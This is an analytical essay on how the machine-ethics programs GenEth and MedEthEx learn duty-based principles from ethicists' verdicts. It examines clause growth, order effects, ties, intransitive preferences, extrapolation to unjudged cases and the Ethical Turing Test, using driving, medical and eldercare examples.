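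GenEth relearns its principle after each case, but the resulting clauses look as if it had patched them. Between Cases 3 and 4, one clause gains a bound on harm, the lane clause is unchanged, and the collision clause is new. According to a calculation from the published scores, a patching program that made the same choices between equally suitable bounds would have produced the same clauses after each of the four cases. Only the order of the clauses indicates that GenEth relearned the principle. The lane clause comes second after Case 2 and first after Case 4, and a program that edited clauses in place would not have needed to move it.

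### Why the order of cases still matters

When the program rebuilds a principle, it doesn't keep a bound merely because an earlier principle contained it. But it still has to choose when several bounds fit the verdicts equally well. In Case 4, GenEth chose a clause about collision for the hay bale. An equally suitable clause about harm would have produced a tie later, in Case 6, instead of a wrong verdict.

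One simple rule would account for this choice: raise whichever bound needs the fewest steps and, if two need the same number, take the duty that comes first in the list. In the new clause, collision and harm would each have to rise five steps, from −4 to 1, and collision is listed first. The rule also fits GenEth's other choice in Case 4, where the autonomy clause needed either one step on harm or four on collision, and GenEth raised harm. (It doesn't explain why the speed bound in the final principle is higher than necessary.)

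If GenEth does follow this rule, the car learned to take control to prevent collisions rather than injuries because of the order in which the ethicist described the features. Collision comes before harm in the list because the ethicist mentioned it in Case 1, while harm to persons first came up in Case 3.

The order of the verdicts affects a patching program even more. Suppose the ethicist enters Case 6 directly after Case 3, before the hay bale case. The autonomy clause again needs a bound on harm, and the program must cover Case 6 with a new clause that requires at least 1 on harm. When the ethicist then enters the hay bale case, the principle already gives the right verdict, so the program never adds a clause about collisions.

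| | Hay bale first | Person in front of the car first |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses after Cases 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Clause requiring collision ≥ 1 | Yes | No |
| Advice when a driver is about to scrape an empty parked car | Tie | Leave the driver in control |

The program has learned from the same five verdicts in both columns and gets all five right, but its advice about the parked car differs between the columns. A rebuilding program could avoid this by always processing its stored cases in the same order, regardless of when they arrived. The Andersons don't specify which order GenEth uses.

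The order of the data can still matter when a program relearns all its rules, as a more recent program shows. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) learns safety rules for airport runways and taxiways from accident reports and records of normal traffic. It adds the data in small batches and recomputes its rules from scratch each time. It accepts a batch in full only if it can find rules that fit that batch and all the data accepted so far. Otherwise, it removes examples from the new batch or discards the whole batch, so earlier data always take precedence. To reduce the effect of order, the program starts chronologically and, if it has to discard too many batches, tries again in random orders.

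GenEth keeps every verdict and prompts the ethicist to resolve contradictions. The order of cases can still indirectly affect the principle, because GenEth suggests what type of case might refine it further. If the ethicist follows these suggestions, the current principle influences which cases are used to learn the next one. Relearning can't undo this influence, since it uses only the cases that someone has entered.

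### How much earlier advice changes

Patching leaves sound clauses unchanged, which is useful to anyone who relies on the system's earlier advice. Rebuilding can change them, although none of GenEth's published revisions altered a clause that a patching program could have kept.

*MOSS* (2025), a method for learning stable sets of rules, measures stability by the proportion of rules that two sets share. The usual formula is twice the number of shared rules divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. But clauses can change a lot while most of the advice stays the same, so the table below also counts the combinations of differentials that the principle accepts only before or only after a revision. Both measures are calculated from GenEth's published principles.

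| Revision | Proportion of clauses shared | Combinations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 to Case 2 | 0 | 30 of 125 |
| Case 2 to Case 3 | 1 | None |
| Case 3 to Case 4 | 0.4 | 1,460 of 10,125 |

The first revision kept none of the clauses, yet three quarters of the combinations were unaffected. In Case 4, the tightened clause accounts for only 200 of the changes. The other 1,260 are combinations newly accepted under the collision clause. If GenEth had instead added a clause with the hay bale's own scores as its bounds, the principle would have gained only 12 combinations. A patching program that added the same collision clause would have changed as much advice as GenEth did. The stability of earlier advice depends more on how general the new clauses are than on whether the program patches or rebuilds the principle.

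*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repairs small rules that vote on how to label a text. One such rule marks any product review containing the word "star" as positive. When the rule mislabels a one-star review, the program adds an exception. It chooses the set of repairs that changes the fewest rule outputs on the labelled examples, partly to avoid fitting a few examples too closely. It can also leave some rules wrong about some examples, because other rules can outvote them. In MedEthEx and GenEth, every clause must be right about negative cases, because one faulty clause is enough to make the whole principle accept a case that it should reject.

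Another worry is that a learner that changes its mind as little as possible may never reach the truth. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) study a learner that ranks the possible states of the world by plausibility. After each observation, it moves the most plausible states that fit the observation to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. They show that it can't learn everything that less conservative learners can, but that with a suitable initial ranking it succeeds if there are finitely many possibilities and it receives both positive and negative data.

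Duty principles on a fixed scale meet both conditions, and each verdict supplies a positive and a negative case. The theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't apply directly to patching clauses, but a similar conclusion follows from a simple argument. As long as the verdicts are compatible, a patching program can always repair the principle by raising the bounds of the faulty clauses and then adding a clause for each positive case this excludes, with the case's scores as the bounds. The repaired principle may have more clauses than it needs. The program also has to store the old cases, because the principle alone doesn't show which positive cases a higher bound would exclude.

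### Withdrawn verdicts, cost and audit

Rebuilding makes it easier to correct a mistaken verdict. GenEth lets the user edit and delete cases. If the ethicist withdrew Case 4 before entering any more cases, the program would relearn from Cases 1 to 3, and both the bound on harm and the collision clause would disappear. A program that only raises bounds and adds clauses would keep both. To undo them, it would need to record which verdict led to each change and check that no later verdict depended on that change.

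Speed is the usual argument for local repair. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) reports an average update time of 179 seconds for a system that traces which old records a changed definition affects and reprocessed only 14.7% of them, against 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. Such savings hardly matter for six driving cases. The smallest repair can also be slow to find. Li and colleagues prove that their version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly, although their method finds exact solutions in acceptable time with up to 200 labelled examples.

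A system can also save time without changing the result. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to a program that learns logical rules, includes an exercise in which the reader processes data in two stages, saving the work from the first. This produces the same rules as learning from all the data at once. A version of GenEth with many more cases could use the same approach.

Batzoglou's results seem to favour patching more strongly. In all nine comparisons, repairing the best formula so far solved more problems than repeatedly prompting the language model for a new one, by 6.2 to 25 percentage points. But each new attempt started from the original prompt, with no information about earlier errors, and a language model can easily fail to find a correct formula. GenEth's search uses every stored verdict, and a complete and consistent principle always exists if those verdicts are compatible.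 The comparison is therefore a good reason to patch when a search often fails, which isn't the case for GenEth.

A patching program can log which verdict raised each bound, but its current principle may depend on the whole history of revisions. An auditor can reproduce a rebuilt principle without that history, given the stored cases, their order and the program's tie-breaking rules. The Andersons have not published GenEth's tie-breaking rules, so nobody can fully check its principle this way from the papers alone.

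Rebuilding also makes clause numbers unreliable as labels. Anderson and Anderson write that clause 4 of the six-case principle covers Case 1 and clause 5 covers Case 5. But in the printed principle, the fourth clause is about speeding and covers Case 5, while the fifth is about autonomy and covers Case 1. Their description and the printed clauses may come from different runs. The mismatch is harmless in a paper, but in a deployed system it would attach the wrong precedent to a decision.

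One remedy is to record each rule's origin in the rule itself. *XAI-LAW* (2026), a tool for modelling criminal law, learns rules from court judgments and adds them to rules based on the criminal code. When a learned rule contributes to a verdict, the output marks the verdict as relying on earlier judgments. GenEth already stores links between cases and the clauses they satisfy, so it could identify each clause by its cases and show the ethicist which clauses had changed after every rebuild. With so few verdicts, this would keep much of the continuity of patching while still letting the ethicist withdraw a mistaken verdict. Patching makes more sense once people have reviewed and approved the clauses individually, because they would have to review again every sound clause that a rebuild altered.

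## Why clauses multiply

Covering a missed case usually adds a clause, while raising a bound leaves the number of clauses unchanged. Neither MedEthEx nor GenEth has a published step that deletes a clause. A GenEth rebuild could in theory produce a shorter principle, but the number of clauses never falls in the published series. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Principle | Verdicts | Clauses | Fewest possible |
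|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth, driving | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| MedEthEx, conference paper | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MedEthEx, journal article | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eldercare robot | Not stated | 10 | Unknown |

The first five driving cases need at least four clauses, but Anderson and Anderson don't print a principle for them. Liao and colleagues list the robot's ten clauses, taken from *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, but not the verdicts behind them. If the clauses came from GenEth's procedure, in which each new clause must cover at least one positive case that the earlier clauses don't, the experts judged at least ten cases.

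### One clause for each sufficient reason

A clause joins its bounds with "and", so it can't require an advantage on one duty or another, which the driving cases require. In Cases 2, 5 and 6 the expert wants the car to take control, with a differential of −2 on autonomy each time, but the driver is drifting in Case 2, speeding in Case 5 and about to hit someone in Case 6. A clause covering both Case 2 and Case 5 could not require an advantage on lane, because Case 5 has none, or on speed, because Case 2 has none. It would therefore let the car take control for no reason, with differentials of (0, 0, −2, 0, 0). This is the reverse of the expert's verdict in Case 1, which was to leave the driver alone.

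The program has to split positive cases between clauses whenever a single clause covering them would also cover a negative case. This is true of any two of Cases 1, 2, 5 and 6, so each of the four needs its own clause.

Of the other two driving cases, Case 4 (the bale of hay) can share a clause with Case 6, and Case 3 (the hospital run) can share one with either Case 1 or Cases 4 and 6. A four-clause principle can therefore fit the verdicts equally well whether it treats the hospital run as a matter of the driver's autonomy, with the speeding excused, or as a matter of preventing harm.

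A rule never needs more clauses than there are verdicts, provided the verdicts are compatible. The rule in the MedEthEx article reaches this limit, with four clauses for four verdicts. In the conference version, five verdicts also produce four clauses, because one clause covers both the chemotherapy patient and the patient with an irrational fear of medication.

The scale also limits the number of clauses, but any realistic training set will run out of verdicts long before reaching that limit. On MedEthEx's scale of three duties, a principle can have at most 61 clauses before one lies wholly inside another. With seven duties, each running from −4 to 4, the limit is 273,127.

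### A clause that no verdict needs

GenEth's principle for all six driving cases has one clause more than the minimum. The right-hand column shows which training cases meet each clause as printed. (As noted above, Anderson and Anderson swap the clauses for Cases 1 and 5.)

| Clause | Covers |
|---|---|
| staying in lane ≥ 1 | Case 2 |
| prevention of collision ≥ 1 | Case 4 |
| harm to persons ≥ 1 | Cases 3, 4 and 6 |
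| speed limit ≥ 1 and harm to persons ≥ −1 | Case 5 |
| staying in lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm to persons all ≥ −1 | Case 1 |

The collision clause covers only the hay bale case, which the harm clause also covers. GenEth sets a positive case aside as soon as one clause covers it. If it learned the clauses in the printed order, it added the collision clause for the hay bale and then the harm clause for Cases 3 and 6, without checking whether the collision clause was still needed. Bratko had criticized this weakness of covering programs in 1999.

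A cleanup step would be easy to write. The program would delete each clause in turn and restore it only if a positive case was no longer covered. Deleting a clause cannot make a principle cover a new negative case, so the principle would stay consistent.

But the shorter principle gives different results. The driving scales now allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and 2,092 of them meet only the collision clause. Without it, no clause mentions collisions. Suppose the driver is about to wreck an empty parked car, and taking control would be four steps better on collision, two worse on autonomy and no different otherwise. The shorter principle would leave the driver in control, whereas the published one gives a tie. Anderson and Anderson's informal summary includes avoiding damage to vehicles, so it would no longer describe the principle accurately.

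A preference for short principles conflicts with the Andersons' preference for general ones. GenEth keeps the collision clause because it has no rule against surplus clauses. The clause happens to protect something that most people would want a car to protect, but it does so badly, because it produces a tie instead of requiring the car to avoid the parked car.

### Finding the shortest principle

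A program can easily find the fewest clauses for six verdicts, because there are only 203 ways to divide six cases into groups and it can test each group by taking the lowest score on every duty. With 20 verdicts, the number of ways rises to about 52 trillion.

Testing pairs of cases isn't enough to find the minimum number of clauses either. Suppose the positive cases include (−1, 2, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (2, 2, −1), along with a fourth verdict, (−1, −1, 1). Any two of the first three can share a clause, but all three cannot. Their lowest scores on each duty are (−1, −1, −1), so a clause covering all three would also cover (1, 1, −1), the reverse of the fourth verdict. In the driving and medical cases, testing pairs happens to give the right minimum.

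Finding the shortest principle is NP-hard in general. The proof uses graph colouring, where points joined by a line must have different colours and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. Each point represents a positive case, each line joins two cases that can't share a clause, and each colour represents a clause. With two duties for each point, one can write a compatible set of verdicts that reproduces any such graph and needs at most one clause more than the minimum number of colours. A quick method for finding the shortest principle would therefore give that minimum almost exactly, which is also NP-hard.

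Agreed verdicts are scarce, and a greedy program does little harm if it produces one clause too many. The parked car case suggests that the choice among short principles matters more than reaching the minimum number of clauses.

### The robot's ten clauses

The eldercare robot's principle looks less arbitrary if one sorts its bounds into the advantages each clause requires and the losses it allows. Clause numbers follow Liao and colleagues. A clause allows no loss on any duty missing from its row.

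| Clause | Advantage required | Losses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immobility, 2 | Commitments 1, good 2; any on readiness, harm, non-interaction, autonomy |
| 2 | Immobility, 1 | Commitments 1, good 2; any on readiness, harm |
| 3 | Autonomy, 1 | Readiness 3, good 1 |
| 4 | Good to patient, 1 | Readiness 3 |
| 5 | None | Readiness 1 |
| 6 | Non-interaction, 1 | Readiness 3, good 1, autonomy 1 |
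| 7 | Harm, 1 | Commitments 1, good 2; any on readiness, non-interaction, autonomy |
| 8 | Commitments, 1 | Readiness 3, good 2; any on non-interaction, autonomy |
| 9 | Readiness, 3 | Good 2 |
| 10 | Harm, 1 | Commitments 1, good 1, immobility 1; any on readiness, non-interaction, autonomy |

Seven of the ten clauses each require an advantage on a different one of the seven duties. The other three are a second clause for immobility, a second for harm, and one that requires no advantage. The driving principle has the same pattern, with one clause for each reason to take control and one that protects the driver. A duty that can sometimes decide the matter by itself needs its own clause, so the number of duties strongly affects the number of clauses.

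Clauses 7 and 10 are nearly duplicates. Both require a one-step advantage on harm and differ only in the losses they allow on two other duties. Clause 7 lets the action be two steps worse on the patient's good but no worse on immobility. Clause 10 lets it be one step worse on each. About five sixths of the combinations that meet either clause meet both.

A single clause that took the lower bound on each duty would cover everything the two clauses cover now. It would add only the combinations in which the action is exactly two steps worse on the patient's good and exactly one step worse on immobility, which make up one in 42 of the combinations it would accept.

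If the training cases require both clauses, there must be a verdict that rules out this corner. The bounds imply that the experts preferred an action that was two steps better for the patient's good and one step better on immobility, even though it was at least one step worse on harm. Clause 2 would cover such a verdict if the action was no worse on autonomy or non-interaction. Alternatively, one of the two clauses may be a leftover, like the collision clause. Only the training cases could show which explanation is right. Liao and colleagues list the relation between the principle and its cases among the things they have yet to represent.

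### Do more clauses mean more ties?

Each new clause gives an action another way to count as preferable, so ties might increase with the number of clauses. The table shows the share of all combinations of differentials that produce each outcome, calculated from the published bounds. Many of these combinations would never arise in a real dilemma, so the shares describe the principles rather than how often a user would see each outcome.

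| Principle | Clauses | One action preferred | Tie | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, after Case 1 | 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Driving, after Cases 2 and 3 | 2 | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0 |
| Driving, after Case 4 | 3 | 34.9% | 65.0% | 0.1% |
| Driving, after Case 6 | 5 | 28.7% | 71.3% | 0 |
| The same without the collision clause | 4 | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0 |
| MedEthEx, journal article | 4 | 79.3% | 20.7% | 0 |
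| Eldercare robot | 10 | 51.6% | 0.5% | 47.9% |

The expectation holds for the driving principle from Case 2 onwards. The collision clause alone accounts for almost a third of the final ties, and deleting it would turn all those ties into clear preferences. Autonomy always differs by two steps in this dilemma, and counting only comparisons with that difference leaves the final share at about 71%.

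The robot's principle has twice as many clauses as GenEth's driving principle but almost no ties, because each clause requires more. The five driving clauses have nine bounds above the bottom of the scale, fewer than two each, and any two of those clauses can support opposite actions. The robot's ten clauses have 56 such bounds, and only two of the 45 pairs can conflict in this way. The drawback is that the robot's principle gives no answer for nearly half the combinations.

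Almost all the robot's ties come from Clause 10, the near-duplicate. It conflicts with Clause 2 when, for instance, one action is a step better at preventing immobility and the other is a step better at avoiding harm. Clause 7 allows no loss on immobility, so it can't conflict with Clause 2. Without Clause 10, the robot would prefer the action that better prevents immobility even if it were four steps worse on harm, so a tie may be an improvement.

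The other conflicting pair, Clauses 4 and 9, appears in one of Liao and colleagues' own examples, where the battery is low and nothing else is happening. Charging scores 2 on readiness and −1 on the patient's good, while looking for a task scores −1 on readiness and 1 on the patient's good. Clause 9 supports charging, and Liao and colleagues treat charging as superior to every other action. But looking for a task is two steps better on the patient's good and three steps worse on readiness, which is just within Clause 4's limit, so the two actions tie under the published bounds.

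### Preferences that run in a circle

Anderson and Anderson say that a principle is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A sorting program relies on transitivity because it doesn't compare every pair.

The driving principle isn't transitive. Suppose A differs from B by (−2, 1, 0, 0, −2) and B differs from C by (1, −2, 0, 0, −1). The lane clause accepts A over B, and the collision clause accepts B over C. The difference between A and C is the sum of the two lists, (−1, −1, 0, 0, −3), and no clause accepts A over C. C is preferable to A, since it is better on collision, lane and harm and equal on the rest.

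Both steps in this example are ties, because the principle also accepts B over A and C over B. This limits the problem. A calculation from the five clauses shows that the driving principle's clear preferences never form a cycle, so any list of actions contains at least one that no other action beats. A program could find such an action by comparing every pair instead of sorting the list.

The problem starts where Liao and colleagues' argument for transitivity fails. They reason that if A meets a clause when compared with B, and B meets the same clause when compared with C, then A meets it when compared with C. This is correct if every bound is zero or higher, or so low that it excludes nothing. It fails for a bound of −1, because two losses of one step add up to a loss of two.

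With the robot's principle, even clear preferences can run in a circle. Take three actions that differ only on two duties:

| Action | Readiness | Good to patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 |

Clause 4 ranks A above B, because A is a step better for the patient and only two steps worse on readiness. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But C is four steps better than A on readiness and two steps worse for the patient, so Clause 9 ranks C above A. No clause supports the reverse of any of these rankings. They form a cycle because the robot's rules allow a two-step loss of readiness for a one-step gain for the patient, but not a four-step loss for a two-step gain.

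No ranking of these actions is correct, and the result depends on where the program starts. Suppose it goes through a list and switches whenever the next action beats its current choice. It ends with C if the list runs A, B, C, with A if it runs B, C, A, and with B if it runs C, A, B. In each case it could have chosen an action that its principle ranks higher. The robot can repeat its decision about ten times a second, so if the order of the list varied, it might keep switching actions while nothing around it changed.

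More verdicts would not necessarily help, because the tests for completeness and consistency look at one pair of actions at a time. Sometimes the verdicts themselves create the circle. The combination of MedEthEx's verdicts that rules out fixed weights, because it adds up to zero on every duty, also yields a ring of nine actions, all within the scale from −2 to 2. On non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy they score:

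(2, 2, −1), (−2, −2, 2), (0, 0, 0), (2, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 1), (0, 0, −1), (0, −2, 1), (0, 2, −1), (0, 0, 1)

Each action differs from the one before it by exactly the scores of a positive case, and so does the first from the last. Any principle that reproduces the four verdicts must therefore prefer each action to the one before it and the first to the last, which forms a cycle. This cycle never arises in MedEthEx, because its dilemma has only two actions and doesn't allow scores of 0 or −2 on autonomy. It might arise in a robot that used the same principle to choose among many actions.

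The driving verdicts don't force any such problem. A strict ranking of the duties, with harm first, then collision, lane, speed limit and autonomy, reproduces all six. Written as clauses, it is no longer than GenEth's principle:

- harm ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 0 and collision ≥ 1
- harm and collision ≥ 0, and lane ≥ 1
- harm, collision and lane ≥ 0, and speed limit ≥ 1
- harm, collision, lane and speed limit ≥ 0, and autonomy ≥ 1

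This principle is transitive and ties two actions only when they score the same on every duty. It would also have the system take control to prevent the collision with the parked car. But it is rigid, because one step of speeding would always be enough to override the driver. Liao and colleagues doubt that duties generally form a hierarchy, and the medical verdicts support that doubt, because a ranking cannot produce the ring of nine. In the driving cases, though, GenEth's ties and failures of transitivity come from how few bounds it sets, not from the verdicts or the number of clauses.

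### Does the list only restate the cases?

MedEthEx produced four clauses from four verdicts, and GenEth produced five from six. A critic could fairly say that a principle this long is just the list of cases in another notation. The reduction in numbers is also modest. Nine bounds replace the 13 nonzero scores in the six driving cases, and eight bounds replace the ten in the four medical cases.

Anderson and Anderson reply, in part, that listing every preference over a large set of actions would be difficult or impossible, whereas a rule can give provisional answers in cases nobody has judged. Their best example is MedEthEx, where Anderson and colleagues report that four clauses were enough for all 18 cases of the dilemma.

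The clauses settle very different numbers of cases. The autonomy clause settles all nine fully autonomous refusals. Of the nine compromised refusals, the harm clause settles six and the clause from the virus case settles two. The clause about large benefits settles only the last one, the facial surgery case on which MedEthEx trained. Anderson and colleagues write that this clause covers the last remaining cases, but by their own scores the harm clause already covers the other two that meet it. Within the dilemma, then, the critic is right about one of the four clauses.

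Anderson and Anderson also reply that a system can explain its choice of action by identifying the clauses responsible and citing the cases behind them as analogies. They reject case-based reasoning, which works directly from similar past cases, because it would not yield the "distilled core" of ethical decisions they want. Clauses do add something to an explanation, because they identify which features of a case are supposed to matter.

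A clause can also lead the system to cite the wrong cases. If the car took control to protect a bumper, the system would cite the collision clause and the bale-of-hay case behind it. But the larger advantage in that case was on harm to persons, so an ethicist would hardly accept it as a precedent for protecting bumpers. A plain list of cases would at least have kept the scores for both collision and harm to persons.

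Whether the objection succeeds in the long run depends on how the number of clauses grows. If it levels off while verdicts keep arriving, the principle is summarising those verdicts. For MedEthEx it levels off at four, but only because the dilemma is so small. In the driving example, the minimum number of clauses after each verdict is 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, a series too short to extrapolate. Since most clauses correspond to a duty that can decide a case by itself, the number should level off once no more duties are added. But GenEth prompts for a new duty or a wider scale whenever two verdicts clash, and a new duty will often need its own clause.

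## What the learned clauses say about cases no expert has judged

A duty principle applies to many more cases than the experts have judged. Some of its answers for the other cases follow from the assumption that satisfying a duty more fully never makes an action worse. Anderson and colleagues call the rest somewhat speculative.

### Implied and speculative cases

An expert's verdict in favour of an action implies the same verdict in any unjudged case that is at least as favourable to that action on every duty. For example, in driving Case 5, the expert wanted the car to take control from a driver who was greatly exceeding the speed limit without an excuse. If the same driver were also drifting out of the lane, there would be even more reason to take control.

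Any other unjudged case that the principle covers is speculative. In Case 5, taking control was four steps better on speed, but GenEth's clause requires only one step. The clause therefore also supports taking control from a driver who is only slightly over the limit, although no expert has judged that case.

If a new verdict contradicts the principle in an implied case, it must also conflict with an earlier verdict. Suppose the principle prefers an action whose differentials x are at least as high on every duty as those of a judged case q. If the expert prefers the other action, the new positive case is −x. The sum of the two positive cases, q − x, then has no positive entry, so no change of bounds can satisfy both verdicts.

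In a speculative case, the expert's verdict cannot clash with an earlier one in this way. As long as the action the expert prefers is better on at least one duty, the program can always change its clauses to fit the verdict. Every counterexample that a program can repair by raising bounds is therefore a speculative case in which the expert contradicted the program's answer. Driving Case 5 was one of these, because the expert had not counted speeding against a driver in any earlier verdict.

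The two principles differ greatly in how far they go beyond the expert verdicts. The four medical verdicts imply just over half of the combinations that MedEthEx's principle accepts. GenEth's final driving principle accepts 15,610 of 18,225 combinations, but the six driving verdicts imply only 1,645, or about a tenth (calculated from the published scores). The driving principle should therefore be much easier to contradict than the medical one.

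### MedEthEx's 18 cases

MedEthEx's best-known result is that its four clauses decide all 18 cases of the dilemma. In their published order, the clauses decide nine, two, six and one. The first nine are the fully autonomous refusals. The verdict on the life-saving antibiotic implies the decisions in these nine, because no other case in the dilemma gives a stronger reason to override the patient.

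The other nine cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous. The table shows the principle's advice in each and where it comes from.

| Harm the treatment would prevent | No improvement in quality of life | Some improvement | Great improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept (implied) | Accept (judged: virus drug) | Try again (judged: facial surgery) |
| Some | Try again (speculative) | Try again (judged: chemotherapy) | Try again (implied) |
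| Severe | Try again (speculative) | Try again (implied) | Try again (implied) |

Of the 14 cases outside the training set, 12 are implied and two are speculative. The result therefore depends more on the assumption that more is never worse, and on a good choice of training cases, than on the learning algorithm's extrapolation.

Anderson and colleagues show that the principle gives an answer in every case, but they don't report separate expert verdicts on the other 14. They describe the check as open-ended, since anyone can construct further cases and see where they fall. If nobody can find one that contradicts the principle, the accepted region is better verified than before.

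The dilemma's 18 cases and their reverses also occupy only 36 of the 729 points in the space, or about 5%. Anderson and colleagues planned to try the principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and to add justice as a fourth. Those dilemmas could include combinations that never occur when a patient refuses treatment, such as two actions that respect autonomy equally, and the principle's verdicts on them would be more speculative.

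### Choosing the next case

A case whose verdict already follows from earlier verdicts can't improve the bounds, so the most useful case to judge next is one the existing verdicts don't settle. In the conference paper's series, the case of the patient with an irrational fear of antibiotics was informative because it came first. If the expert had already judged the chemotherapy case, the program would have learned nothing from the antibiotics case, because trying again has higher differentials on harm and benefit there than in the chemotherapy case, and the same one on autonomy.

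A good case also separates rules that fit the verdicts equally well, as the parked car does for the two bounds available in driving Case 4. In the medical dilemma, for example, MedEthEx's chemotherapy clause requires an advantage of at least 1 on non-maleficence and sets no limit on beneficence. If the clause instead required an advantage of at least 1 on both duties, and the other clauses stayed the same, the principle would still reproduce all four verdicts.

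To choose between them, the ethicist needs a case in which trying again would prevent harm but not improve the patient's quality of life. Suppose a patient refuses a preventive tablet because of a false rumour. The tablet would spare him some harm later but wouldn't make his life better in the meantime. Trying again has differentials of (2, 0, −2) on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

| Bound on beneficence | Advice | If the expert would try again | If the expert would accept |
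|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (no limit) | Try again | Keep the clause | Raise the bound and cover the new case |
| 1 | None | Cover the new case | Keep the clause and cover the new case |

Of the two speculative cases in the dilemma, the one with milder harm is the better one to ask about first. If the expert would try again to prevent some harm, that verdict also implies trying again to prevent severe harm, so one answer would settle both cases. Asking about severe harm first would leave the milder case open if the expert gave the expected answer.

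The ethicist could have used the tablet case instead of the chemotherapy case. Assuming the verdict was to try again, the four verdicts would then have implied the right answer in all 18 cases without speculation.

GenEth's help system has a guidance feature that suggests the next case. Anderson and Anderson don't explain how it does this, so it is unclear whether it searches for speculative cases, compares rival bounds or does something simpler.

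The search for informative cases conflicts with the Andersons' reliance on verdicts that ethicists agree on. Ethicists agree most readily when the reasons on one side are much stronger, but only cases with nearly balanced reasons fix a bound precisely. If ethicists disagree about those cases, the project can't use them for training. The program will still give advice about them, because its clauses apply to cases whether or not experts would agree about them.

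### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test," based on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The system passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but Anderson and Anderson set no threshold in advance.

The overall agreement of 88% includes the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Of the other four, two disagreed on three questions each, one on four and one on seven. Without the project's ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%.

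GenEth's principles reproduce their training verdicts by construction, so the 60% of questions that were training cases test only whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts. Only the remaining 40% or so test the principles on new cases, and the overall percentage combines the two groups.

Not all the new questions test speculation, as the two about driving show. In one, a driver who is alone starts to brake for a bale of hay, this time with no mention of a vehicle behind. If braking will avoid the hay whoever is in control, the actions differ only on autonomy and the differentials are the same as in Case 1, so Case 1 already implies the answer. In the other, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, which is a speculative extension of Case 5. The published principle supports taking control if doing so scores two steps better on speed, but returns a tie if it scores one step better.

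Anderson and Anderson stress that, on every question, a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the system. All five agreed with it on 17 questions. The other 11 received 17 dissenting answers, with never more than two on the same question, so six must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. The project's ethicist, who had helped to train the system, never dissented. The four outside ethicists were therefore evenly split on the six questions with two dissenters, and the majority on each depended on the project's ethicist.

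The most contested domain was treatment reconsideration, the subject of MedEthEx. In 2006, the team had said it started with medicine partly because biomedical ethicists had a high level of agreement. Anderson and Anderson respond that autonomous systems are unlikely to work in this domain because it is too ethically sensitive, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains.

They also expect better results from rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features more clearly. That would remove some misunderstandings, but it could also make the test easier by drawing attention away from considerations the system doesn't record. An ethicist might notice such a consideration in a plain description, but would be less likely to if the question pointed only to the recorded features.

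### Later checks and practical use

Dyoub and Lisi (2025) observe in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most implementations of machine ethics are evaluated only informally or not at all. Nobody appears to have repeated the Ethical Turing Test on GenEth's principles with a new panel, but Dyoub and Lisi show another way to look for errors, using a version of MedEthEx's dilemma in which a care robot's patient refuses medicine.

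Dyoub and Lisi's rules are fuzzy, meaning that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. When a patient refuses medicine, the robot estimates the risk of physical harm from the severity of the patient's condition and the patient's mental state. It then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again now. The rules passed a check for structural faults such as contradictions, loops and redundancy. Dyoub and Lisi then compared them with a reference model built with domain experts, which also considered the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. The rules lacked this factor.

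After adding the factor and the missing rule, they ran two test cases, and one passed. In the other, the reference required support of more than 0.7 for trying again later, but the rules produced only 0.64. Although this was a small demonstration on hand-written rules, comparing them with what experts said matters revealed a missing factor, whereas GenEth prompts for a new duty only when two verdicts clash. GenEth could therefore miss a duty that no pair of verdicts has yet required, even if its principle is complete and consistent on all its training cases.

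In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) discuss an earlier, simulated version of the Andersons' eldercare robot, which chose among six actions using a principle that divided the space of comparisons into 13 regions. They point out that rules this complex may fail to express people's values, and that programmers may implement them incorrectly.

Dennis and Fisher see producing the scores as a particularly neglected problem. The case studies for the systems they survey, including GenEth, either use very simple methods to assess the situation or supply the information ready-made. A robot can score its readiness by measuring its battery, but it has no comparable way to measure the good of a patient. It may also have to finish the assessment in a fraction of a second.

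A scoring error can make the system treat one judged case as another. In driving Case 6, a person is in front of the car and taking control has differentials of (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). If the sensors miss the person, the last number becomes 0 and the principle leaves the driver in control, as the verdict in Case 1 requires. Further training of the principle would not prevent this. Dennis and Fisher propose using separate components to assess each ethical feature and a central component to apply the rules to the results, so that engineers can verify the rules and the assessments independently.

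### Hooker and Kim's objection to intuitions

Implied cases are only as reliable as the verdicts that imply them. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argued that moral intuitions are a poor foundation. They write that an intuition is not an argument, and that experimental philosophers have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's.

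That last claim matters most against the Andersons, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hooker and Kim acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite examines whether ethicists behave consistently with their ethical beliefs and doesn't study their intuitions directly. An ethicist could judge a medical dilemma well and still fail to follow their own principles.

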